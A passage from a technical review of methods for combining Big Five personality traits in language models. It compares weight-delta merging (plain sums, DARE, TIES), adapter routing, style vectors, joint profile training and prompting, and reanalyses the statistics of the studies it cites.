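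A router can give extraversion a large weight when a user announces a promotion and a small one when the user describes a bereavement. A fixed sum would use the same weight in both conversations. Adsul and colleagues describe a finer-grained router, LoRA-Flow, which computes new weights at each step of generation, so one word in a sentence can draw mainly on the agreeableness adapter and the next on the extraversion adapter.

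Routers that use only the topic of a prompt would be much less useful for traits than for tasks. Adsul and colleagues find the 100 training examples most similar to the prompt and weight each adapter by how many of them come from its dataset and how similar they are. In one example, an adapter for common-sense questions received a weight of 0.60 and three related adapters shared the rest. But if all the trait adapters were trained on the same everyday situations, a prompt would be equally close to the training data of each, and the nearly equal weights would amount to a fixed average. A personality router also needs the target profile as a second input, because the prompt doesn't specify how agreeable the developer wants the model to be.

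Routing doesn't remove interference, because two adapters that are active together still produce the same kind of cross-layer terms as a fixed merge. A router that selects one adapter at a time avoids these terms, but then that step of the reply shows only one trait. If the weights must sum to 1, two equally important traits each run at half strength, as in an average. The advantage of routing is that training can reduce an adapter's weight on the prompts where a combination goes wrong.

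### Fixed sums that worked for styles

The best evidence against giving up on fixed sums comes from writing style, in two studies that changed weights. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on opposite versions of the same answers, such as concise and verbose ones, which GPT-4o-mini had written. They subtracted one fine-tuned model from the other to get a style vector:

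σ = θ₊ − θ₋

A style vector, unlike a trait delta, leaves out anything both fine-tuned models learned. Wang and colleagues combined two styles by adding both vectors to the instruction-tuned Qwen, θ + λ₁σ₁ + λ₂σ₂, and varied the strengths λ₁ and λ₂.

Each style measure formed a roughly flat plane when plotted against the two strengths, as additive effects would. An interference term proportional to λ₁λ₂ would twist the plane, because the effect of one vector would depend on the strength of the other. Wang and colleagues judged flatness from the plots and did not fit an interaction term, so they could have missed a modest twist. They also never combined more than two styles.

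Some of the planes were tilted, which means that a vector for one style also changed another. Wang and colleagues measured all five styles in each fine-tuned model before combining anything. The table below, calculated from their test scores, expresses each change as a percentage of the change produced by training directly on that style:

| Training contrast | Length | Word difficulty | Sentence complexity | Negative sentiment | Rudeness |
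|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise to verbose | 100 | −2 | 19 | −11 | 0 |
| Easy to hard words | 1 | 100 | 12 | −25 | 0 |
| Simple to complex sentences | 7 | 27 | 100 | −12 | 0 |
| Positive to negative | 2 | −16 | 0 | 100 | 9 |
| Polite to rude | 0 | −49 | 3 | 52 | 100 |

Rudeness training made the text about half as negative as negativity training did, but negativity training barely made it ruder. A single similarity score would not show this difference, because a cosine is the same in both directions. Wang and colleagues report a cosine of 0.54 for sentiment and politeness, which compares effects on the output, not weights.

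The side effects were already in the training data. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to change only one style at a time, but its rude answers were also gloomier than its polite ones, scoring 2.56 against 1.81 on the sentiment measure, where higher means more negative. The fine-tuned models closely reproduced this difference, scoring 2.54 and 1.89. Separate experts combined at the output would also have learned it from this data.

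Wang and colleagues also compared ways of setting the strength of one style. They rescaled each style so that the two poles scored 0 and 1 and measured the squared distance from a straight line. The average was 0.007 for style vectors, 0.013 for fine-tuning on mixed data and 0.022 for mixing the two models' output probabilities. Mixing probabilities did particularly badly beyond the poles. This is not evidence against DExperts, which adds scores rather than probabilities. Averaging the two models' activations at every layer also gave 0.007, but it requires running both models.

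Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis combined five attributes: sentiment, politeness, formality, simplicity and humour. They trained a LoRA adapter for each pole, interpolated between the two poles with a weight αᵢ, and averaged the results with mixing weights λᵢ that sum to 1:

θ = Σ λᵢ[αᵢθᵢ₊ + (1 − αᵢ)θᵢ₋]

Raising αᵢ reliably raised the score for attribute i and had a comparatively small effect on the other four. The main exceptions occurred when humour, formality and simplicity were combined. Some models trained on one of these attributes also scored high on another, so the mixture was more neutral than the models at the corners. Even in these combinations, an attribute responded as expected until the mixing weight of the attribute correlated with it exceeded roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis leave open whether such correlations are inherent, as they would be if polite text were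 always more formal.

Their attributes were probably easier to separate than personality traits. Unlike Sun and colleagues' trait deltas, the adapters were nearly perpendicular, apart from those for some opposite poles and for politeness and humour. Each attribute also had its own kind of training text. The simple model was trained on children's stories, the formal one on answers to online questions and the humorous one on picture captions. The classifiers that scored the results were trained on the same collections, so they may have given higher scores for matching genre as well as style.

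The mixing weights also limit the result, because five equally weighted attributes each get only a fifth of their full strength. A developer gets smooth control within a range, but the result doesn't show that five attributes can all be strong at once. For a single attribute, scores stayed predictable to about one full step past either pole, and then the text deteriorated quickly.

A third study, *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026), also supports addition. It extracts one direction for each style and combines styles such as "pessimistic" and "poetic" by simple arithmetic. This pair is a mild test because both styles are easy to recognise in the same sentence.

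### Training on the whole profile

Unlike training separate experts, joint training gives the model all five target scores at once and teaches it to write for that profile, so training can correct bad interactions between traits. PsychAdapter (Vu et al., 2026) turns continuous scores into layer-by-layer adjustments, while *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) puts the profile in the model's input.

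In the first of FATE-5's two training stages, a small network learns to convert five trait scores, each from 0 to 100, into 64 vectors that precede the user's text as if they were words. The language model's weights stay fixed while this network trains on about 46,000 examples. About 30,000 come from BIG5-CHAT and have one trait high or low and the others neutral. The other 16,000 are Reddit comments by people with known scores on all five traits.

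The network also learns to answer questionnaires. Cho and colleagues drew 200 random profiles and worked out how a person with each profile should answer every item. Because they drew each trait independently, these profiles include combinations that are rare among real people and absent from BIG5-CHAT.

In the second stage, the first network stays fixed and a LoRA adapter learns to make the replies more natural. For each of 200 profiles, the model writes five candidates, and a larger model rates their naturalness and estimates the personality they show. The reward is

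r = naturalness − λ × (error in the estimated profile)

The adapter then learns to prefer the candidate with the highest reward over the one with the lowest. Without the second term, the most natural reply could get the highest reward even if it no longer showed the requested personality.

To test the result, Cho and colleagues had two copies of a model with different random profiles talk to each other for ten turns. Judges chose which speaker showed more of a given trait, so guessing gives 50%, and rated how natural the dialogue was. In a separate test, the models answered two questionnaires that training had not used, and the researchers compared the resulting profile with the target. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

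| Method | Trait accuracy, AI judges | Naturalness, AI judges | Trait accuracy, people | Naturalness, people | Questionnaire error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | 77.3 | 2.6 | 78.5 | 20.2 | 28.8 |
| PsychAdapter | 77.0 | 14.7 | 71.2 | 53.6 | 28.8 |
| DPG | 66.7 | 33.8 | 69.9 | 66.2 | 28.5 |
| FATE-5 | 75.3 | 43.0 | 78.7 | 67.8 | 10.5 |

FATE-5's advantage is that it combines recognisable traits with readable dialogue. On trait accuracy alone, the AI judges preferred another method for each of the three language models tested. People rated simple prompting as more natural, with a score of 74.4. The human scores come from only ten dialogues per method, so the difference between 78.7 and 78.5 is not meaningful.

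Always answering with the midpoint would give a questionnaire error of about 28.9, so steering, PsychAdapter and DPG recovered almost nothing of the intended profile on this measure. But only FATE-5 had trained on questionnaires, and one of the two test questionnaires, the BFI-2, is an extended version of one used in training. The error therefore partly reflects how much practice each method had with this kind of question.

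Questionnaire training also improved trait accuracy in dialogue. When Cho and colleagues removed it, that accuracy fell from 75.3% to 51.3%, almost to chance. The dialogues alone evidently did not teach the input network to distinguish profiles. PsychAdapter reached 77.0% with the same dialogues and no questionnaires, so the problem seems specific to this way of feeding in the profile.

The low error over random profiles is good evidence that the five traits can vary separately in FATE-5's questionnaire answers. If raising extraversion always raised agreeableness, profiles high in one and low in the other would produce large errors. The dialogue test is weaker evidence of this, because judges scored each conversation only on the trait its topic was meant to bring out. A model could have become more neurotic in every conversation about social events without lowering its score.

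Cho and colleagues did not compare FATE-5 with merged deltas, so their results don't show whether joint training is better than adding. The nearest comparison is DPG, which changes weights by generating a LoRA adapter from the whole profile, but never adds separately trained traits. Cho and colleagues also built their own versions of PsychAdapter and DPG for this setting and trained them for the same number of steps as FATE-5's first stage, so the original systems might do better.

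### What each approach costs

The alternatives to a fixed sum shift the cost to different stages. For a developer who controls five traits and then wants to add a sixth, the main costs are:

| Approach | Model runs per token, five traits | Work needed for a sixth trait |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum of deltas | 1 | Train one delta and retune the coefficients |
| DExperts | 11 | Train an expert and an anti-expert |
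| Language model arithmetic | 11 | Write two prompts |
| Adapters with a router | 1, with extra computation for active adapters | Train an adapter and usually the router |
| Joint training on a profile | 1 | Label new data and retrain |

The 11 runs are two for each trait and one for the base model. If the experts are LoRA adapters, they can share one copy of the base weights, which saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of runs. Wang and colleagues did not test combining styles at the output because even two styles would have needed five models.

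Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, point out that training a separate fine-tuned model for every combination of N behaviours requires 2ᴺ training runs, or 32 for five traits that are either on or off. A model that takes the trait profile as an input needs only one, and FATE-5 takes fairly little compute to train, since each run fits on a single GPU. But adding a sixth trait still changes the input network, and the second-stage adapter would then probably need retraining too.

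Radevski and colleagues avoid most of this by training one input vector for each behaviour, then training an "and" vector on pairs of behaviours while keeping everything else fixed. The "and" vector also worked for behaviours left out of its training and for sets of three. Models using this method followed combined instructions better than models using LoRA adapters merged with DARE. A new behaviour needs only one new vector, so the approach keeps much of the convenience of adding deltas.

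Their behaviours were ones a program can check, such as answering in French, in 10 to 50 words or in capitals. Most of these can coexist without affecting each other, though the list contained a clash between German, which capitalises all its nouns, and English title case.

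## What happened when five personality deltas were merged

Sun and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on adding trait deltas. They merged five at a time, one for each Big Five trait, and the traits followed the coefficients much less closely than when they added a single delta. They attribute this to interference, but the single-delta and five-delta tests also differed in another way that could explain much of the drop.

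### The 128 merged models

Picking the high or the low pole for each of five traits gives 2⁵ = 32 profiles. For each profile, Sun and colleagues added the five chosen deltas to the base model with a common coefficient of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, which makes 128 merged models. One of them, for example, is

θ = θ_base + 0.3(φ_high O + φ_low C + φ_high E + φ_high A + φ_low N)

They ran the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model of similar size. Training one delta took about 40 minutes on two GPUs, and merging the deltas required only arithmetic.

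The limit of 0.4 per delta keeps the sum of the five coefficients at or below 2.0. Above that total, for example at 0.5 each, the merged models followed instructions less well on the AlpacaEval test. A single delta caused no notable drop at any coefficient up to 2.0. Distance from the base model may not explain the difference. If the five deltas have equal length and an average cosine similarity of 0.3, their sum at 0.5 each is about 1.7 times as long as one delta, so the merge moves the model less than a single delta at 2.0 does. The average similarity would have to exceed 0.55 for the merge to move it further. The drop may therefore be a sign of interference, though it concerns general ability rather than the traits.

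Sun and colleagues scored each merged model in two ways. They gave it the interview version of the Big Five Inventory, with GPT-4o assigning the scores. They also prompted it with "Tell me about yourself in 300 words" and ran the answer through LIWC-22, a program that counts words in psychological categories. Each trait's word-use score is the average of five categories. For conscientiousness, these are achievement, drives, time, morality and discrepancy (words such as "should").

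They then calculated the correlation between each trait's coefficient and its score. Their graphs plot low-pole coefficients as negative numbers, so a low-extraversion delta at 0.4 counts as −0.4. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rise in a straight line with the coefficients, however steep the line is, so a trait whose score moves by a tenth of a point can have the same correlation as one whose score moves by two points.

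### How closely the traits followed the coefficients

These are the average correlations over the five traits:

| Method | Llama, questionnaire | Qwen, questionnaire | Llama, word use | Qwen, word use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.575 | 0.548 | 0.180 | 0.192 |
| Plain sum + DARE | 0.646 | 0.613 | 0.304 | 0.242 |
| TIES | 0.577 | 0.313 | 0.209 | 0.103 |
| TIES + DARE | 0.623 | 0.608 | 0.282 | 0.248 |
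| Changing neuron activations | 0.429 | 0.327 | 0.209 | 0.231 |
| Prompt with adjectives | 0.834 | 0.883 | 0.289 | 0.364 |
| Prompt with descriptions | 0.888 | 0.922 | 0.194 | 0.186 |

DARE raised the questionnaire correlation by about 0.07 in both models. TIES alone made no difference in Llama but lowered the correlation sharply in Qwen, and Sun and colleagues do not explain why. Adding DARE to TIES in Qwen brought the correlation back to about the level of DARE with a plain sum. The row on neuron activations is for NPTI, a method that leaves the weights unchanged and amplifies or suppresses neurons associated with a trait while the model runs. NPTI did worse than a plain sum of deltas on both questionnaires.

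The averages hide large differences between traits:

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, plain sum | 0.548 | 0.694 | 0.686 | 0.525 | 0.420 |
| Llama, DARE | 0.547 | 0.772 | 0.712 | 0.641 | 0.560 |
| Llama, adjectives | 0.536 | 0.877 | 0.962 | 0.910 | 0.883 |
| Qwen, plain sum | 0.509 | 0.531 | 0.668 | 0.406 | 0.626 |
| Qwen, DARE | 0.544 | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.519 | 0.715 |
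| Qwen, adjectives | 0.782 | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.943 | 0.904 |

Neuroticism was the weakest trait in Llama and agreeableness the weakest in Qwen. DARE helped most with these two and with agreeableness in Llama. It did not improve openness in Llama, but the adjective prompt did no better than the merges on that trait, so the difficulty may lie in the base model or the questionnaire. Unmerged Llama already scores 4.24 on openness, so a merge toward high openness can raise the score only a little.

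The same explanation does not fit agreeableness, even though its base score is also 4.24. Training on the low pole lowered Llama's agreeableness to 1.33, the largest change from the base model for any trait. High and low agreeableness should therefore have been among the easiest to tell apart after merging, and they were easy to tell apart with the adjective prompt. Something in the merge made agreeableness harder to control, and side effects from the other four deltas are a likely cause.

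### Prompting as a rival

In the adjective prompts, the model was asked to imagine being a person with five listed qualities for each trait. The qualities were preceded by "very" for high intensity, "a bit" for low intensity and no modifier in between. The description prompts used ChatGPT's description of each trait. Neither type of prompt needs training, and both did better than every merge on the questionnaire.

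The questionnaire suits prompting because a model that has just read that it is very sociable can repeat its instructions when asked whether it is outgoing and sociable. The ranking changed on word use, which gives the model less to repeat. The description prompts had the best questionnaire scores but did worse than DARE merges on word use in both models. The adjective prompts did slightly worse than DARE on word use in Llama and much better in Qwen.

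The prompts also specified traits at up to full intensity, while the merges scaled the trained deltas by at most 0.4. A merge with coefficients of 1 might have matched the prompts on the questionnaire, but the AlpacaEval results suggest that the merged model would have followed instructions badly. On this evidence, a prompt works better for a developer who only needs a model to describe itself as extraverted and agreeable.

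All the word-use correlations are low, perhaps partly because of the scoring. The published formula averages the five categories without reversing any of them. The agreeableness score therefore rises with both positive tone and negative emotion, although a more agreeable writer should use more of the first and less of the second. Unless Sun and colleagues reversed such categories in their code, a rise in one cancels a fall in the other, and even a perfectly controlled model would get a mediocre score.

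### Why DARE might have helped

Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to less interference between overlapping weights. That explanation seems doubtful because, algebraically, random dropping does not reduce the expected overlap between two deltas.

A small part of the gain may come from tuning. The researchers tried five settings each for DARE and TIES on merges with coefficients of 0.4. They kept a drop rate of 0.5 for DARE and a trim rate of 0.7 for TIES, which gave good trait correlations. As the paper's appendix defines it, this trim rate keeps the largest 70% of entries, compared with the usual 20% for TIES. The final comparison used the same kind of correlation, and the plain sum had no setting to tune.

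Rounding is another possible explanation, which nobody seems to have tested. Sun and colleagues trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, a typical size for a weight, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 0.00012 apart. If both models are stored this way, fine-tuning can only move such a weight by whole steps, and with a learning rate as low as theirs, many weights would move by one step or none. If a one-step change is then multiplied by 0.4 and the merged model is saved in the same format, the weight rounds back to its original value. DARE at a drop rate of 0.5 first doubles the changes it keeps, so a one-step change that survives becomes 0.8 of a step and rounds up to a full step.

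Under a plain sum, two deltas that both move a weight one step in the same direction also reach 0.8 and survive rounding. Rounding would then erase what is distinctive about each trait and keep some of what the traits share. Sun and colleagues don't state the format of the merged weights, so this may not have happened. An easy way to find out would be to save the plain sum in 32-bit numbers and score it again.

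Their paper calls the DARE improvement significant but reports no test of the difference. If each of the 128 models is treated as one observation, a correlation of about 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the gain for any one trait could easily be due to chance. The consistency of the result is more convincing, because DARE beat the plain sum on the questionnaire in nine of the ten combinations of model and trait and tied in the tenth.

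### The narrower range of coefficients

The evidence that the deltas interfere with each other is the fall in correlation from above 0.9 with one delta to about 0.58 with five, but a narrower range of coefficients could also have contributed to that fall. The single-delta test used coefficients from 0.1 to 2.0 for each pole, while the merge used only 0.1 to 0.4. A narrower range lowers a correlation even when nothing else changes, just as height predicts weight less well among people of similar height.

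Sun and colleagues do not estimate the size of this effect, so the calculation here is not theirs. Suppose the trait score is a straight line plus noise:

score = a + bα + ε

If s is the standard deviation of the coefficients and σ that of the noise, the correlation is

r = bs / √(b²s² + σ²), which rearranges to r / √(1 − r²) = bs / σ

The right-hand side is the signal-to-noise ratio, and it shrinks in proportion to s. For coefficients of ±0.1, ±0.2 and so on up to ±2.0, s is 1.198. For ±0.1 to ±0.4 it is 0.274, or 0.229 times as large. A single-delta correlation of 0.95 has a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.04. Multiplying by 0.229 gives 0.70, and converting back gives a correlation of 0.57. The result depends heavily on the starting value:

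| Correlation over ±2.0 | Expected over ±0.4, with no interference |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 |

The single-delta correlation is reported only as "above 0.9", which is too imprecise to show how much of the fall the range explains. The range alone would explain the whole fall if that correlation was 0.95, but less than half of it if the correlation was 0.99.

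The weakest assumption is that scores change in a straight line with the coefficient. Openness had already reached 5.00, the top of the scale, at a coefficient of 1, so raising the coefficient to 2 could not increase it. If scores flatten at the ends, they change faster near zero than a straight line implies. Narrowing the range would then lower the correlation less than the table shows, leaving more of the drop to be explained by interference. The opposite would be true if scores changed slowly at first and then faster. The noise may also differ from what I assumed, because Sun and colleagues repeated every experiment five times, and a correlation calculated from averages of five runs contains less noise than one calculated from single runs.

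The correlation can fall by more than the range effect without interference, because the other four deltas have side effects on extraversion. Suppose each delta has the same effect as it does alone, and these effects add. Across the 32 profiles, extraversion is high equally often whether another trait, such as agreeableness, is high or low. The side effects are therefore unrelated to the extraversion coefficient and act as extra noise. If each of the other four deltas moves extraversion half as much as the extraversion delta does, the correlation drops to 1/√(1 + 4 × 0.25) = 0.71 with no other noise.

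The range problem does not affect comparisons between merge methods, because all the methods used the same coefficients. On the signal-to-noise scale, DARE improves on the plain sum by about 20% in Llama and 18% in Qwen.

The easiest way to isolate interference requires no new training. Of the 200 single-delta models that Sun and colleagues made from Llama, 40 have coefficients of 0.4 or less. Recalculating the single-delta correlations from those 40 would remove the difference in coefficient range. Scoring the same models on all five traits would also measure the side effects of each delta alone, and those measurements could be used to predict every merged score.

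### What the merged scores leave out

Each published correlation relates a trait to its own coefficient. There is no five-by-five table showing how much each coefficient changed the other traits, such as how much the agreeableness coefficient changed extraversion. A merged model in which changing any trait also changed two others could therefore produce the same averages as one in which the traits were separate but noisy.

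Sun and colleagues also gave all five deltas in a merge the same coefficient, which they list among the limits of their study. This rules out profiles such as very extraverted but only slightly agreeable, and nobody knows how much tuning each coefficient separately would help. Separate tuning could give a neuroticism delta with a weak effect a larger share of the total of 2.0, and could give the agreeableness delta in an already agreeable model a different share for each pole. Sun and colleagues did not merge two, three or four trait deltas, so their results do not show whether control declines steadily with each addition.

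In both of their tests, the model answers questions about itself after being told to imagine being a real person. Zhu and colleagues found that prompt format can hide interference in merges of skills, and a merged personality might likewise seem coherent in an interview but not in a conversation about a late delivery. Self-descriptions can also be poor predictors of behavior. *Personality in weight space*, the website of a project that trained personality adapters for the small model Qwen3.5-4B, compares self-ratings on the Big Five Inventory with a judge's scores for ordinary answers. Across 100 adapters, the correlation was 0.40 for extraversion, 0.04 for openness and −0.15 for agreeableness. The base model tended to agree with any statement, which distorts self-ratings. This should affect free answers scored by GPT-4o less, but they are still self-descriptions.

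Sun and colleagues also merged trait deltas with other kinds of deltas, and most of these merges worked. A model fine-tuned to play Beethoven scored 2.4 on extraversion. Merging its character delta at 0.6 with the high-extraversion delta at 1.4 produced a model that scored 3.9 and called itself "a social butterfly". They used the same coefficients to add each of the ten trait deltas separately to a Korean and a Chinese version of Llama. The trait score moved in the intended direction in 18 of 20 cases. The exceptions were high conscientiousness in Korean, where the conscientiousness score fell from 4.00 to 3.38, and low neuroticism in Chinese, where the neuroticism score rose. A trait delta at 1.4 can evidently still work alongside another large change to the weights, perhaps because extraversion has less in common with a character or a language than with agreeableness.

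### Later tests on weights

*Fusian* (Chen and Pan, 2026) retested the method on one trait at a time, using Qwen3-14B and the Myers-Briggs types, which sort people by four pairs of opposites such as thinking and feeling. The task was to hit a target intensity, such as 70% extraverted. Scaling a single delta gave an average correlation of 0.62 between target and result, and an average error of 11.4 percentage points. It worked well for thinking and feeling, with a correlation of 0.84 for each, but failed for intuition, with a correlation of −0.15.

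A single delta, with no others to interfere with it, produced a correlation of about 0.6 here, the same level that Sun and colleagues attributed to interference among five deltas. The models, traits and scoring all differ, which limits the comparison, but the result shows how much these correlations depend on the test.

Prompting did far worse in this study. Qwen's correlations were 0.08 and 0.17 with two styles of prompt, and the larger commercial model gpt-5-mini reached only 0.35 with the better one. Chen and Pan asked for exact percentages, whereas Sun and colleagues used words such as "very" and "a bit", which models seem to follow much better than numbers.

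Chen and Pan's own method saves adapters at many points during training on one trait, then trains a small network to mix them for each target. It reached a correlation of 0.88. On one trait, replacing the learned mixture with straight-line interpolation between the two nearest adapters cut the correlation from 0.97 to 0.53. So trait scores can be far from linear in the weights even along a single trait's training path, which is another reason to treat the range calculation as rough. Chen and Pan have not yet combined different traits.

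Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result for addition in *Persona Cartography*. They trained ten LoRA adapters, one for each pole of each Big Five trait, on the same Llama model that Sun and colleagues used. When they added the low-conscientiousness and high-extraversion adapters together, each of those two traits scored close to its level with its own adapter alone. The other three traits were harder to predict. When they varied the strengths of the openness and neuroticism adapters, each trait responded mostly to its own adapter. They describe the adapters as combining approximately additively across six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

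Their training data may explain the good result. BIG5-CHAT trains a model to imitate replies that show one trait, so the model also learns whatever else those replies have in common. Baines and colleagues first trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The same teacher model wrote both replies and was told to vary only the target trait, so the adapter had little to learn from the features they shared. A second stage of training, on the model's reflections about itself, did not have this contrast.

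Some shared effect remained. A control adapter trained with the instruction not to vary any of the five traits still made Llama apologise more often for mistakes it had not made, and the increase was almost as large as with the high-agreeableness adapter.

With five adapters at random strengths, accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU usually stayed steady until the strengths totalled about 2, then became much more likely to fall. This agrees with the limit that Sun and colleagues found, even though the training and test were different. Larger models lost less accuracy, so the limit may be a problem mainly for small ones.

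The project behind the Qwen3.5-4B adapters reached a less favourable verdict. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), a draft account of it, describes 134 adapters, 100 of them for adjectives that psychologists use to mark the Big Five. The project combined these into one direction in the weights for each trait, then added ten mixtures of the directions to the model, such as extraversion with agreeableness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the answers to 24 prompts on all five traits. Despite its title, *Additivity of the Big Five steering axes*, the project's page on this test, concerns weights and not activations. For each mixture it gives the residual

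r = d(A+B) − (dA + dB)

where d is the change in the five scores. The median residual was 53% of the predicted change and 2.5 times the judge's noise, and the project concluded that the traits do not add.

That conclusion looks too strong. Each d is a difference between two noisy averages, and the residual combines three of these differences, so it can contain errors from six averages. If those errors are independent, noise alone makes the residual √6, or about 2.4, times as large as the noise in one average (2 times if all three changes share a baseline). The observed ratio of 2.5 is only slightly higher than 2.4.

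The project also scaled the mixtures to the same length as the single directions, so each direction in an equal mixture of two has 71% (1/√2) of its original strength. Even a perfectly additive model would therefore fall 29% short of dA + dB, and the formula on the page does not correct for this.

The mixture of high extraversion and low conscientiousness stood out, missing the prediction by more than 100% at three of the four strengths tested. The project's interpretation is that opposing traits combine worse than reinforcing ones, but the only other opposing mixture, high agreeableness with low openness, behaved much like the rest. Baines and colleagues had also combined high extraversion and low conscientiousness in Llama without trouble.

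## What cosine similarity between two deltas measures

Sun and colleagues found that the traits in their five-trait merges followed the coefficients only loosely. To find the cause, they computed the cosine similarity between each pair of their ten deltas, one for each pole of each trait, and found values above 0.3 throughout. They took this as a sign that the deltas change many of the same weights and therefore interfere when added.

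Taken at face value, that range includes the five pairs of opposites. The high-extraversion and low-extraversion deltas point partly the same way, although one makes the model outgoing and the other reserved. If cosine similarity measured how alike two traits are, it should be negative for these pairs. Sun and colleagues explain that all ten deltas come from training on dialogue, so each contains "common conversational structures and affective expressions" as well as its own trait. On school maths problems, the fine-tuned models' activations hardly differed from the base model's, so whatever the deltas share seems to matter mainly in conversation.

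### How large is 0.3?

Two random directions in d dimensions have an average cosine similarity of zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For a model with eight billion weights, the standard deviation is about 0.00001, so a similarity of 0.3 is far larger than chance would produce.

Deltas trained from the same model on text in the same format will nearly always be more similar than chance, so a similarity above chance is only weak evidence that they encode the same trait. The deltas of the maths and coding models that Lee and colleagues merged had a similarity of roughly 0.26, judging by the length of the merged delta, even though maths and coding are different traits.

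A more useful standard is the similarity between two deltas for the same trait, trained with different random seeds. (The seed sets the order of the training examples and any random starting values.) Suppose a delta consists of a part p that every training run reproduces and a part that is peculiar to one run. If the peculiar parts are unrelated to each other and to everything else, the similarity ρ between two runs on the same trait is the reproducible share of the delta's squared length. For two traits a and b,

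cos(φ_a, φ_b) = cos(p_a, p_b) × √(ρ_a ρ_b)

Dividing the observed similarity by √(ρ_a ρ_b) therefore gives the similarity of the reproducible parts. Psychologists use the same formula to correct the correlation between two unreliable questionnaires. For an observed similarity of 0.3, the corrected values are:

| Same trait, two seeds | Corrected similarity of the two traits |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.33 |
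| 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 0.86 |

Sun and colleagues do not report the similarity between runs repeated with different seeds, so their 0.3 could mean that two deltas have a modest amount in common or that they are almost the same but very noisy. The correction would also be too large if all ten training runs used the same situations in the same order, because the parts peculiar to each run would then resemble one another.

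### The same trait trained twice

*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* describes a project that trained 134 personality adapters for Qwen3.5-4B, then retrained 40 of them on the same data from a second random starting point. The two versions of a trait had an average cosine similarity of only 0.018. For different traits trained from different starting points, the similarity was about 0.0013, according to *Weight-space geometry of the 134-adapter zoo*, a page on the project's site.

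The low similarity comes from the way LoRA works. In the product BA, A starts at random values and B starts at zero. In this project A hardly moved during training, by 1.5% of its length according to *Weight-space geometry*, another of the site's pages. The adapter could therefore respond only to the part of a layer's input that lies along the 64 random directions in A. Let G be the change that training would make to a weight matrix without this restriction, and let P be the projection onto those directions. The adapter learns roughly GP, and a second run with its own random directions learns GP′. With r random directions out of d,

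⟨GP, GP′⟩ ≈ (r/d)² ‖G‖² and ‖GP‖² ≈ ‖GP′‖² ≈ (r/d) ‖G‖²

The cosine similarity between the two deltas works out to r/d, or 64/2560 = 0.025, even though G is identical in both runs. The project measured a shrinkage of 0.0265.

The adapters had still learned the same traits. Each of the 40 retrained adapters was closer to its own original than to any of the other 133 originals. The similarities between pairs of traits also followed nearly the same pattern with both seeds (correlation 0.997).

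Cosine similarities between LoRA adapters are only comparable when the adapters share a starting point. If a developer downloads an extraversion adapter from one source and an agreeableness adapter from another, the similarity will probably be close to zero, however much the traits have in common. Both adapters could still make the model more talkative, and the two effects could add up.

Sun and colleagues list no adapter among their training settings and seem to have trained all the weights directly. Without a random A, two runs on the same trait should produce deltas with a cosine similarity much higher than 0.018, so that figure is not a baseline for their results.

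### What a common part does to a sum

Suppose each delta has length 1 and consists of a common part s and a trait part u:

φ_i = s + u_i

Let s hold 30% of the squared length, and let the trait parts be perpendicular to s and to one another. Every pair of deltas then has a cosine similarity of 0.3, although the traits themselves have nothing in common. Adding n deltas gives n copies of s and one copy of each u. The squared length of the sum is

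‖Σφ_i‖² = n² × 0.3 + n × 0.7

because lengths along the same direction add before squaring, while perpendicular ones add after it. For five deltas this is 7.5 + 3.5 = 11, and the common part accounts for 7.5/11, or 68%.

| Deltas added | Common part's share of squared length | Each trait part's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 2 | 46% | 27% |
| 3 | 56% | 15% |
| 5 | 68% | 6% |
| 10 | 81% | 2% |

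The merged delta mostly changes conversational style, and the five trait changes in it are small. The traits don't cancel one another. But to keep the shared style change no larger than it is in one fine-tuned model, the developer must set each of the five coefficients to 0.2, which leaves every trait at a fifth of its trained strength.

The common part might also explain why large merges followed instructions less well. In the merges by Sun and colleagues, its strength equals the sum of the five coefficients, so the limit of 2.0 on that sum could be a limit on the common part, without any interaction between traits. They did not test any single delta above 2.0. Raising one to 2.5 would be an easy test, since the common part would then be as strong as in a five-trait merge at 0.5 each.

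Some evidence counts against this explanation. Adapters in *Persona Cartography* showed a similar limit of about 2, even though adapters for opposite poles had negative cosine similarities, which suggests a smaller common part.

### How the common part could hide a trait

A common part can also make the traits look harder to control than they are. Suppose the shared conversational style makes a model sound more neurotic. Both the high-neuroticism and low-neuroticism deltas then include this effect, and a merge of five deltas adds it five times. A merge meant to lower neuroticism has to offset the increase from all five.

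Let b be the effect of the trait part on the score and m the effect of the common part, both at a coefficient of 1. For a merge of five deltas with coefficient α,

score = a ± b α + 5m α

with a plus sign for the high pole and a minus sign for the low pole. A single delta has m in place of 5m. With the coefficients used in the merges (0.1 to 0.4) and no other noise, the correlation between signed coefficient and score works out as

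r = 1/√(1 + (25/6)(m/b)²)

If m is half of b, the correlation is 0.70. For a single delta with coefficients up to 2.0 it would be 0.97.

The scores of the ten fine-tuned Llama models give rough estimates of both effects. Half the gap between the high-pole and low-pole scores is b, and the distance from the base score to the midpoint between the poles is m. The last column gives the correlations that Sun and colleagues found for the plain sum:

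| Trait | b | m | Predicted correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.47 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.44 | −0.20 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Extraversion | 1.27 | +0.42 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Agreeableness | 1.68 | −1.23 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
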